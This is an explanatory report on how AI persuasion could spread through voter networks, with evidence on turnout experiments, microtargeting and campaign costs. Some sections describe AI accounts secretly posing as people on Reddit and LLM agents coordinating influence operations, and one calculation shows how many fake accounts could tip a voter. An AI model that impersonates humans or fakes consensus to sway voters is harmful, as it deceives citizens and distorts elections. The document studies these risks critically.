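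A complex contagion spreads only when people get repeated confirmation from others, which friends in a close-knit cluster can give each other. If the people in the cluster are undecided, having few ties to other clusters also helps the message spread, because it keeps out the other side's reply. An electorate is therefore most exposed to a complex contagion where undecided people know one another well, and best protected where its divisions separate one side's committed supporters from the other's.

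*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion about long links. A person who normally needs two active contacts to become active occasionally does so after only one. For the result to hold in a network of n people, the chance of this has to be well above 1/√n, which is one in 1,000 for a million people. The message then spreads slowly along local links through these rare early changes, until the active stretch is long enough for two of its random long links to reach the same distant person, and the message starts spreading there too.

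Eckles and colleagues think such early changes are common. Studies of how behaviour spreads have found that many people adopt a behaviour when only one of their contacts has, and that a second adopting contact raises the adoption rate less than fivefold. In simulations on hundreds of real social networks, random long links also made messages spread faster.

But their result holds only if most people who change their minds don't change back. If people reconsider from scratch every round, the early adopters change back before they can influence anyone else, and long links may again be weak. Political preferences may behave this way near an election. In Ohio, for instance, the support that Working America's canvassers had won in late summer had disappeared by election day. A cascade that would eventually reach everyone may also be too slow to do so before the vote.

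### Experiments on turnout

To measure how far influence spreads, researchers have to treat randomly chosen people and then observe others. Comparing the votes of friends isn't enough, because friends tend to be alike anyway. The best-known experiments are about turnout, which is easier to study than vote choice because American public records show whether a person voted but not for whom.

*Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) reports two field experiments in households with two registered voters. Canvassers gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or a pitch about recycling, and Nickerson compared turnout among the other registered voters in those households. The recycling pitch was a placebo, so in both groups someone had opened the door and listened.

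In both experiments, about 60% of the effect passed to the other person in the household. If the appeal made the person at the door 10 percentage points more likely to vote, it made their housemate about 6 points more likely. With two people, that is a spread factor of 1.6.

Such influence could spread widely only if it also reached people outside the home. Dahlgaard's *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels* cites an experiment in which Sinclair and colleagues (2012) found that the effects of mailings spread within households, but found no evidence that they spread between them. Under Watts's condition, a cascade keeps growing only if each mobilised voter mobilises more than one other on average. If each mobilises an average of 0.6 housemates and nobody outside the home, the cascade stops after one step.

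The Facebook experiment tested a much larger network. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Bond and colleagues put a message encouraging people to vote at the top of about 60 million adult users' news feeds. It included a link for finding polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had pressed the button, and the faces of up to six friends who had pressed it. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to voting records.

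*Social influence and political mobilization* repeats the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million matched users. The researchers tested the banner at the top of the page separately from posts in the feed about friends who had voted. The 2012 figures for friends are for the banner only, because the posts had no detectable effect on the close friends of those who received them.

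| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout (pp) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect of each close friend who received the message (pp) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Close friends per user | about 10 | about 5 |
| Extra voters, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra voters, through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that for each voter the message mobilised directly, it mobilised between two and five more through friends. Both the direct effect and the effect through friends are uncertain. In 2012, the confidence interval for the direct effect ran from 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points. If the estimate for friends is right, the message could have mobilised anywhere from about one to 17 extra voters for each one it mobilised directly. The 2010 effect per friend was only slightly outside the range that chance alone would usually produce. The totals also assume that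 ten friends have ten times the effect of one.

The results of the two experiments are more consistent on who has influence. Bond and colleagues defined close friends as those in the top fifth for interaction on the site, and in 2010 these friends accounted for all the detectable spread of actual voting. The average user's other 139 friends had no detectable effect on voting, but they did affect who pressed the "I Voted" button, adding an estimated 886,000 clicks. A campaign or researcher who counted clicks would therefore greatly overestimate how many people these friends had brought to the polls.

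The version without friends' faces had a counter showing how many other users had said they voted, but it had no measurable effect on turnout either (0.00 points, standard error 0.28). Adding the faces raised turnout by 0.39 points. People seem to have responded more to friends they recognised than to a large number of strangers.

### From turnout to candidate preference

None of these experiments measured which candidates people supported. Extra turnout also changes the margin by less than the number of added voters when they split between parties. If the 280,000 people who voted because of their friends in 2010 had split 60–40 between two parties, the leading party would have gained a net 56,000 votes nationwide. A campaign that contacted only its own supporters could gain more, since friends often share political views.

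Preferences may spread less easily than turnout. Someone who goes to vote can bring a housemate along without changing the housemate's mind, but someone who has switched candidates has to persuade others, who may have firm views of their own. AI persuasion may be especially hard to pass on, because current models persuade people with dozens of factual claims, and a convert is unlikely to remember more than a few of them. On the other hand, people trust their friends in a way they don't trust a chatbot.

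So it would be a mistake to use the Facebook multiplier to estimate the effect of a persuasion campaign. Nickerson's result is a more cautious starting point. Suppose 1,000 converts each live with one other voter, and preferences pass between them as easily as turnout did. The campaign would gain at most 600 more converts, and fewer if some of the housemates already supported the target candidate.

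### Committed minorities

Groups can adopt the choice of a determined minority when their members want to agree. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) set up ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Participants met in changing pairs and earned money if both partners gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who insisted on a different one.

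Minorities changed the convention when they made up at least about 25% of the group, and smaller ones failed. Near that tipping point, one or two more committed people could determine which name everybody used, much as one person's threshold determines the outcome in Granovetter's square.

This experiment tested arbitrary conventions. Participants didn't care which name won, and they lost money if they kept using the old one after others had switched. Voters who prefer one candidate have a reason to hold out, and no one pays them to match their neighbours. The 25% figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of an electorate can convert the rest.

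It is more relevant to small online discussions, where members may adopt the group's language or its sense of which opinions are acceptable. Seven fake accounts that joined a discussion among 20 real people would make up 26% of the group. Setting them up would be cheap, but they might not change how the real members vote.

### Information gerrymandering

*Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that comes closer to an election. The researchers assigned players to two parties of equal size and showed each player how certain others intended to vote. Players earned the most if their own party won, less if the other party won, and the least if the vote ended in deadlock. A player who expected their own party to lose therefore had a reason to vote for the other one.

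The researchers found that the pattern of links could favour one party even when every player had the same number of links. They call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. It can happen when one party's members appear in many of their opponents' networks, just often enough to look like a majority, while the other party's members appear mostly in one another's networks. Many people in the second party then believe they are losing and switch, but few in the first party do.

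The researchers confirmed the predicted effects with 2,520 human participants. They also showed mathematically that a few "zealots", people or bots who never change their stated intention, could tilt the vote if they occupied the right positions in the network. When both parties gerrymander, the group gets stuck in deadlock, so the parties' advantages don't simply cancel out.

The researchers assigned these players their parties, and the players switched because of the payoffs, so their preferences didn't have to change. The closest real case is strategic voting, in which people abandon a favourite they think can't win. In a plurality election, false signals about how others will vote could change those votes without changing how anyone ranks the candidates. The game is less informative about a two-candidate race, where a voter gains nothing by joining the likely winner.

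### AI accounts as agreeing contacts

A campaign can rarely get several of a voter's friends to support its candidate at the same time. A swarm of coordinated AI accounts, which Schroeder and colleagues warn about in a 2026 *Science* paper, could fake that agreement.

If their targets took them for real people, such accounts would provide what each of these models requires for an opinion to spread. In Granovetter's crowd, they could pose as the missing second rioter. They would count as several separate sources in a complex contagion, and as active contacts in Linear Threshold Ranking. *Complex contagions* (2022) describes how overlapping groups of peers on sites such as Facebook form "virtual" wide bridges between distant places. A swarm could deliberately build such a bridge between clusters by having several accounts befriend the same people on the other side.

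The number of fake accounts needed to switch a voter depends on how many real people the voter listens to. Suppose a voter has ten contacts, none of whom supports the target candidate, and would switch to that candidate if at least 30% of their contacts supported them. If the voter gave fake accounts as much weight as friends, five would be enough, since five out of 15 is 33%. If the voter had 149 contacts, it would take 64.

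The models' weakest assumption is that all contacts have equal influence. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, neither ordinary friends nor a count of strangers who said they had voted detectably affected turnout. An unfamiliar AI account is more like a stranger or an ordinary friend than a close friend. Months of friendly conversation might change that, and people may rely on strangers more to judge what is popular than to decide whether to vote. The turnout experiments don't settle either possibility.

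The evidence that AI accounts exist is stronger than the evidence that they create a convincing appearance of agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations use AI to hold conversations with the public, and research finding that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. But many AI-written posts come from real people who used a chatbot to draft them, so a rising share doesn't show how many accounts are working together.

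One field test showed that AI accounts can pass as people and persuade some of them. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed users' minds several times as often as human comments did, but they decided not to publish the draft after an outcry. These users had asked for counterarguments, however, and the accounts did not back one another up.

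*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests coordination on a simulated social network where some language models play influence operatives and others play ordinary users. When the operatives could identify only which accounts were on their side, they coordinated almost as well as when they discussed strategy and voted on it. They amplified one another's posts and converged on the same message without a human directing them.

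The ordinary users in that simulation were also language models. We can't infer from their reactions how real voters would respond, since a model may be more agreeable than a person or quicker to repeat what it has just read. The simulation is evidence that AI accounts can organise themselves, and the Reddit test is evidence that single AI comments can persuade willing readers. Neither shows whether seeing five AI accounts agree about a candidate changes a voter's opinion more than reading the same argument once.

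## Which voters are most susceptible, and whether targeting helps

In the threshold models, each voter has their own threshold, but most experiments report a single average effect for all participants. If some voters are much more persuadable than others, a campaign gains by finding those voters, or by sending each person the argument most likely to persuade them. Language models can write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost, which is why many warnings about AI and elections mention microtargeting.

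### Opponents and supporters

Lin and colleagues concluded that their US chatbots mostly persuaded the other candidate's supporters and mostly mobilised supporters of the candidate they argued for. But opponents also have more room to move, so this doesn't show that they are more susceptible. A Harris supporter who starts at 5 on the scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) can move 95 points towards Trump but only 5 towards Harris. Most participants started near one end. Judging by the regression, their starting preferences had a standard deviation of roughly 40 points, out of a possible 50. A pro-Harris chatbot could therefore hardly move Harris supporters further towards her, however open they were to its arguments.

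Answers at the end of a scale can also mislead, because they can only change in one direction. In Canada, Carney supporters who had put their likelihood of voting at 100 lowered it by 1.2 points on average after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, while his other supporters raised theirs by 5.4. The drop probably happened because people often answer slightly differently the second time, not because the chatbot discouraged anyone. For the same reason, some of the 5.4-point rise would probably have happened without a conversation. Among all Carney supporters, those who had talked to the pro-Carney chatbot rated their likelihood of voting only about half a point higher than those who had talked to the pro-Poilievre one, a difference that could easily be chance.

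The chatbots' effect on stated votes did not differ detectably between supporters and opponents in either the US or Canada. Lin and colleagues suggest that in the US, the chatbots mostly changed opponents' preferred candidate and made supporters more likely to vote, and that both effects may have added to the candidate's stated votes.

The Massachusetts ballot measure offers a fairer comparison, because its strong opponents and strong supporters had about equal room to move. Each group heard the other side's case and could have moved across nearly the whole scale. The opponents moved 14.8 points and the supporters 5.6. With only 99 opponents in the experiment, that gap is borderline statistically significant. If the gap is real, room to move can't explain it. The opponents may have thought less about the subject, or the case for the measure may have been easier to make.

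In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that pitted AI against expert persuaders, the AI converted 48% of initial opponents into supporters. That share also depends on where the opponents started, because someone at 45 out of 100 needs a much smaller shift to count as a supporter than someone at 5.

The AI's lead over the humans was 8.7 percentage points among people who began fairly opposed (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (at the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues note that the second group had less room to change. If the two groups had started at 30 and 70 out of 100, they would have had 70 and 30 points of room, a ratio of 2.3, almost the same as the ratio between the two leads. Room to change could therefore explain the whole difference.

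### Trust in AI, age and knowledge

Lin and colleagues also looked for other traits associated with larger effects. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides participants into groups whose treatment effects differ, then checks the pattern on participants not used to find it. In Canada, they gave it 19 traits, including education, income, ideology and interest in politics. General trust in AI best predicted the effect, which was larger among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, with almost the same list, the best predictor was age, and the effect was smaller among older people.

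Both analyses were exploratory. The Canadian one used at most 766 people, and searching through 19 traits in a sample that small will often turn up a pattern by chance. The results also differed between the two countries. Trust in AI was not randomly assigned, so people who trust it may differ in other ways, such as how firmly they support a party.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose 14 traits in advance and tested whether each changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. After correcting for multiple tests, they found that only starting attitude and knowledge of the issue did. The AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more, as we would expect if it wins by supplying facts, some of which well-informed people have already heard. Because these figures compare the AI with human persuaders, they don't show that well-informed people are harder to persuade in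 general. The AI beat the humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined.

### Perceived bias

A voter's trust in a chatbot can change, and rival politicians have good reason to undermine it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of undermining it in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters say. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

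Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). Others read that AI models have biases that companies try to correct, with no mention of a side. A control group read nothing.

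| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who completely abandoned the belief was 34% in the control group and 22% in the group that saw the photograph. The 95% confidence interval for the 28% loss is 16% to 40%.

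The true loss may be somewhat larger. Everybody in the experiment had said they at least moderately agreed with the belief, so some would have given a lower answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the change in every group, the conversation itself changed the control group's answers by 1.0 points and the photograph group's by 0.66, a loss of 34%.

People who saw the stronger version of the warning wrote more and argued back more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might respond to the warning by ignoring the chatbot. They found no sign that the warning worked better on strong partisans, or that its effect depended on trust in AI or on how much people said they knew about the topic.

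The experiment measured a belief about economics, so we can't assume that votes would respond in the same way. But it does suggest that the US election results may overstate the effect of a campaign's chatbot, because Lin and colleagues told their participants that the AI was neutral. If knowing that the Harris campaign ran the chatbot reduced its effect by 28%, the campaign's gain of 2.1 percentage points would fall to about 1.5. Most of the effect would remain, and even this reduction would require the rival campaign to warn the voter first.

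### AI labels

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive. Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI, and many still changed their minds.

Commercial advertising provides some evidence on the other side. In Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues' *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people chose between product advertisements made by AI and by humans. The AI advertisements won 59% of the choices overall, but did about 21 points worse when participants correctly recognised them as AI-made. Participants made this judgement themselves, so some may have guessed "AI" because they already disliked the advertisement. Assigning labels at random avoids this problem.

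The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment told participants whose side the message was on, whereas an AI label only shows that AI wrote it. Voters may not mind an argument from a machine unless they think it is being used against them. If so, a law requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI would limit persuasion less than one requiring chatbots to disclose who pays for them.

### When targeting can help

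Differences in susceptibility affect which voters a campaign should contact. Whether it should also send them different messages depends on whether people disagree about which message is best. Suppose two groups of equal size see one of two advertisements, which move them by these amounts in percentage points:

| | Group X | Group Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ad 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

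Showing each group the ad that works best on it has an average effect of 3.5 points, compared with 3 points for showing everyone Ad 1, so targeting gains half a point. If Ad 2 moved Group Y by only 1 point, Ad 1 would work better on both groups and targeting would gain nothing, even though Group X would still be more persuadable than Group Y.

The gain also depends on what we compare targeting with. In this example, targeting gains 0.5 points over showing everyone the best single advertisement. It gains 1 point over choosing an advertisement for each person at random, which would achieve 2.5 points, and 2 points over deliberately showing each group the wrong one, which would achieve 1.5. The gain of 0.5 is the one that matters in practice, because a campaign that wasn't targeting would show everyone its best advertisement.

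Coppock and colleagues found that different groups of Americans responded similarly to the campaign advertisements of 2016, which leaves little for targeting to exploit.

### Experiments with written messages and videos

Targeting did better in a 2022 experiment by Tappin and colleagues, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people first watched one of many videos about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used these participants' answers and a machine-learning model to find which videos worked best on which kinds of people. They then showed over 5,000 new participants the video that had done best overall, a random video, or the one the model picked for them. A control group saw only basic information.

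Targeting by a single trait, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best video. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further gain. The gain from targeting differed considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common type of campaign. The full 70% gain would raise the average effect of the presidential advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied from 0.8 points to about 1.4.

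Tappin and colleagues could learn from thousands of people's reactions, which few campaigns can do. David Rand, a co-author, told MIT News that a company selling goods through Facebook soon learns who bought them, but a political campaign rarely gets reliable information about how people voted.

A language model can tailor a message without such data, by guessing what a person with certain traits would find convincing. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested these guesses on 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. For some, it knew between one and nine facts from a list of ten, such as age, occupation, religion and party. For others, the facts it received were false, and for a third group it had none and wrote the best general message it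 could. A control group read no message. These were the effects in percentage points:

| Issue | General message | Correctly targeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, targeted messages did no better than a general one, and on two issues they did significantly worse. Each additional fact in a message added an estimated 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Renewable energy was already so popular that no message had much effect.

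The NATO results show how much the apparent benefit of targeting depends on the baseline. Correctly targeted messages had nearly six times the effect of wrongly targeted ones, but they were less persuasive than the general message.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have a poor idea of what particular groups believe, or may reduce each group to its most typical member. A message written for a stereotype could put off a real person with the same age and party. They also found that targeted messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people. The Polish experiment found the reverse, so age is a doubtful guide to who is susceptible to AI, although the two experiments differ in country, subject and format.

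Argyle, Busby and colleagues found a similar result on immigration and on politics in schools in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, they assigned each participant to a general message, a message tailored to their background, one of two kinds of six-turn conversation, or a control. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, if they had one. The messages and conversations generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. GPT-4 also knew the participant's background in the conversations, but even combining tailoring with conversation did not clearly beat the general message.

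The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. They rule out a large benefit from tailoring, but they could have missed a benefit of half a point, which might still matter to a campaign in a close race.

### Personalised conversations

Only a very large experiment can detect an effect that small. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation in their 2025 British experiments, which had nearly 77,000 responses. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. The second trained the model on earlier conversations, along with each person's opinions and nine facts about them. The third gave the same information to the reward model that selected the most persuasive reply.

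Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The effect is almost certainly real, but it is less than a fifth of the 2.3 points that the researchers gained by telling the model to provide more information. Argyle and colleagues could have missed an effect this small, so the two studies are consistent.

Lin and colleagues tested personalisation for real candidates in Poland. Without it, the gap between the two rival chatbots was 1.6 points smaller, at about 8.4 rather than 9.9. The confidence interval for that difference runs from the gap shrinking by 6.0 points to it growing by 2.9, so the experiment can't distinguish a substantial benefit from none. One result suggests personalisation might matter more for turnout. Trzaskowski's supporters rated themselves 4.4 points more likely to vote after talking to his personalised chatbot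 than after talking to his rival's, and this effect disappeared when the chatbots were not personalised. But Nawrocki's personalised chatbot had no such effect on his supporters.

All these comparisons measure the value of knowing something about a person before the conversation starts. A chatbot without that information can still answer the person's objections and change the subject if an argument fails. Conversation may therefore provide much of the benefit that campaigns hope to get from personal data. If so, this would limit what privacy laws can do about AI persuasion, because a voter who explains their views to a chatbot gives it the most useful information.

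### Why some studies find larger gains

Targeting looks more effective in research on personality. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies in Britain on openness to experience, or how much people enjoy novelty. A language model scored political advertisements from Facebook on how well they would appeal to open people. Each participant rated ten advertisements and completed a personality questionnaire.

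People rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its openness score was close to their own. For each standard deviation of mismatch, the rating fell by about 0.07 to 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. When GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote advertisements for more and less open readers, the drops were only 0.01 and 0.03, and the first was not statistically significant. Simchon and colleagues calculate that perfect matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch would. They argue that this could decide a close election.

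Those 2,490 people rated an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, but the studies didn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion of a policy or a candidate. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. At that correlation, ratings would account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes. Someone can also find an advertisement persuasive because they already agree with it.

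These studies also use a different baseline. They compare well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones rather than with the best single message for everyone. The same kind of comparison made targeting on NATO look very effective.

Other results that favour targeting need similar care. Meguellati and colleagues describe a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, out-argued humans about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4 was compared with human debaters, so the result combines the effect of the details with GPT-4's general skill. Matz and colleagues compared messages matched to people's psychology with messages that weren't personalised and found that matching helped, though the messages that weren't personalised were not necessarily the best general ones. Simchon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that matching can extend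 to political texts, for example by appealing to fairness or loyalty in a message about climate action.

The evidence is reasonably consistent once we account for these differences. Targeting can clearly beat the best general message when a campaign has data on how thousands of similar people responded, though targeting on one trait may be enough. When a language model has only a list of traits and must guess what will persuade someone, the gain over a good general message is small or absent. The largest gains come from studies that use a weaker baseline or ask people to rate the message.

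Where targeting does help, warning people about it may not remove the advantage. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-targeted political advertisements in three studies, and the targeted versions kept an advantage.

### From a treatment effect to a threshold

These experiments don't directly give the thresholds missing from the network models. A threshold is the amount of persuasion a particular person needs before changing, whereas a treatment effect is the average response to one amount. The results therefore don't justify assigning high thresholds to people who barely moved and low ones to those who moved a lot.

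Suppose one conversation wins over 4 of every 100 people who didn't support a candidate, roughly the US result. If thresholds are spread evenly, a second conversation might win over another 4. It would win over all of the remaining 96 if each needed only slightly more than one conversation, and none if they would never change. The treatment effect of one conversation is the same in all three cases, but an influence campaign would have very different results.

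The missing information also determines whether the mathematical guarantees apply. Corò and colleagues assume that thresholds are evenly spread, which gives diminishing returns. An electorate in which most people need just over one conversation is more like the crowd in Granovetter's model, where one more person can set off a chain reaction.

To estimate thresholds, researchers would have to vary the number of conversations people have. They could randomly assign people to have none, one, two or four, and then ask everyone to rank all the candidates. Suppose the share of people who move the target candidate to first place is 4 percentage points higher after one conversation than in the group with none, 7 points higher after two and 12 points higher after four. If nobody changes back, 4% of people have thresholds of at most one conversation, another 3% need two, and another 5% need three or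 four.

Thresholds in the network models concern social influence, so researchers would have to vary the number of sources as well. They would also need to ask the same people again weeks later, because in the models anyone who becomes active stays active.

Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need many participants. With about 1,150 people per chatbot, Lin and colleagues measured the gap in Harris's vote share to within 1.3 points. Halving that uncertainty would take about 4,600 people per group, with a separate group for each combination of dose and source.

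The closest existing data come from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). In the main set-up, GPT-5 sent participants four persuasive messages on propositions such as the claim that social media make people stupid. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after every message, not only at the start and end.

A sorting algorithm divided 84 of these conversations into two groups. In 44 of them, people barely moved, and the average final change was about 4 points. In the other 40, the average final change was about 44 points, and people typically moved a long way early on, then partway back.

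An algorithm that sorts people into two groups will separate those who moved a lot from those who moved a little, even if there is a smooth range between them, so the two groups here may not mean that some people have low thresholds and the rest have high ones. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that overall movement largely determined the groups and that they need more data. Being asked for a rating after every message may also have changed people's answers. The drift back within a single conversation also doesn't fit a model in which people change once and never return.

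Four messages from one chatbot in a few minutes are also a poor substitute for hearing from four acquaintances over several weeks. Moore and colleagues call for longer studies of how beliefs change and how long the changes last. To apply this work to elections, researchers would also have to ask participants about candidates.

Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models are unrealistic substitutes for real voters, though they would be much cheaper. When a model played the listener, repeating that the proposition was true or false moved it more, on average, than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the model's stated belief by 89 points out of 100, while real arguments moved it by less than one.

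The researchers built a simulator that updates a small network of related beliefs after each message and is less easily swayed by repetition than ordinary models are. Yet its average error in reproducing real people's changes of belief was almost the same (0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary models, on a scale from 0 to 1). The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuader seemed most effective, so a threshold estimated from simulated voters could reflect the simulator more than the electorate.

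## How many voters AI can reach, and at what cost

A campaign's chatbot can't persuade a voter who never replies to it, however low that voter's threshold is. Most experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part. Chen and colleagues tried to account for it when they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertising. The version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives $48 to $75 for a chatbot, as Hedrih reported in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026). In both versions, Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are easier to use on a large scale for now.

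### How the estimate works

The calculation divides the price of reaching one person by the chance of persuading that person:

```
cost per persuaded voter = cost of one view or conversation
                         ÷ share of people it persuades
```

The share comes from a survey experiment on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. A chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later, and Chen and colleagues used the later figure.

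The researchers priced advertising at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view, which campaign professionals told them was typical in 2024. To price chatbot conversations, they spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. When they also offered $1 for taking part, they got 102 conversations for $264. They calculated a third price for Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money.

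| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through social media ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Running the language model costs only about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the rest of the money is spent on finding someone to talk to, so cheaper AI would hardly lower the total cost.

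### The discount for real life

The assumed effect of an advertisement is 0.05 points rather than 5 because people in the experiment had to watch the video and pay attention, which viewers at home don't have to do. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they didn't reduce the chatbot's effect.

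This choice matters more than any other input. Both methods start from the same 5 points, so the comparison depends only on prices and discounts. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an ad view, so it costs less per persuaded voter only if its effect is larger by more than that factor. If a view keeps 1% of its effect, a conversation is 100 times as effective. If it keeps 14%, the median expert's figure, a conversation would be only about seven times as effective, and advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

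Field experiments have found that campaign contact has almost no effect shortly before a general election, which is some reason to prefer the low figure. But doorstep conversations did no better than mail in those experiments, which suggests discounting the chatbot's effect too. If half of that effect persisted outside the survey, the chatbot's cost would rise to between $96 and $147. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the effect, and found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through social media.

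Chen and colleagues also assume a price for advertising at the high end. Google's own figures are $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16, even with the 1% discount. They call their calculation a bounding exercise, and it is most useful as one, showing how cheap chatbots could be if nearly every doubtful input favored them.

"Persuaded voters" here include people who changed their minds about tuition fees. If a conversation changed a candidate's support by 2 points, roughly the immediate effect in Lin and colleagues' US presidential experiment, the chatbot would cost $120 to $184 per persuaded voter.

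A chatbot that is twice as persuasive costs half as much per voter persuaded, provided that people are equally willing to talk to it. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Claude that are now long out of date and found them about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found them more persuasive than such advertisements.

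### Which method scales better

Chen and colleagues state their conclusion about scale more firmly than their figures support. A month of YouTube advertising could reach an estimated 42 million people and, with an effect of 0.05 points, change 21,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes, or one for every 20 users. But the social media advertisements with the $1 payment produced 73 conversations of at least two statements from 8,253 people. If 130 million people, about half the country's adults, responded at the same rate, there would be 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, well above the YouTube total.

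The researchers call this a possible upper limit, because people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations. With the experts' median discount, YouTube would also be well ahead, at about 294,000 votes. So the comparisons of scale and price both depend on the size of the discount. If it is small, advertising is cheaper and easier to scale.

### The Wisconsin campaign

In April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts tried to start AI conversations with more than a million people to help Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, win a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. It worked with Convos, a company that sells AI text messaging, to contact voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced a "virtual assistant" that would answer questions about Taylor's record, and asked people to reply.

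An aggregator site reports that the campaign texted 1,172,587 voters and had 21,316 substantive conversations, at a cost of about $84,000. That is a conversation rate of 1.8% and a cost of about $3.94 per conversation, close to what Chen and colleagues paid. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) quotes Defend Our Courts as saying that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. "Over 10,000" is consistent with 21,316, but it would be an unusual way to report a number that large.

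Taking the larger figure, the number of votes depends on the effect we assume for each conversation:

| Assumed effect | Extra votes for Taylor | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | 426 | $197 |
| 2 pp, of which a third lasts | 142 | $592 |
| 5 pp | 1,066 | $79 |

Nobody measured any of these effects in Wisconsin. The 2-point effect is roughly that of one conversation in the US presidential experiment, and the 5-point effect is what Chen and colleagues assumed. With only 10,000 conversations, a 2-point effect would mean 200 votes at $420 each.

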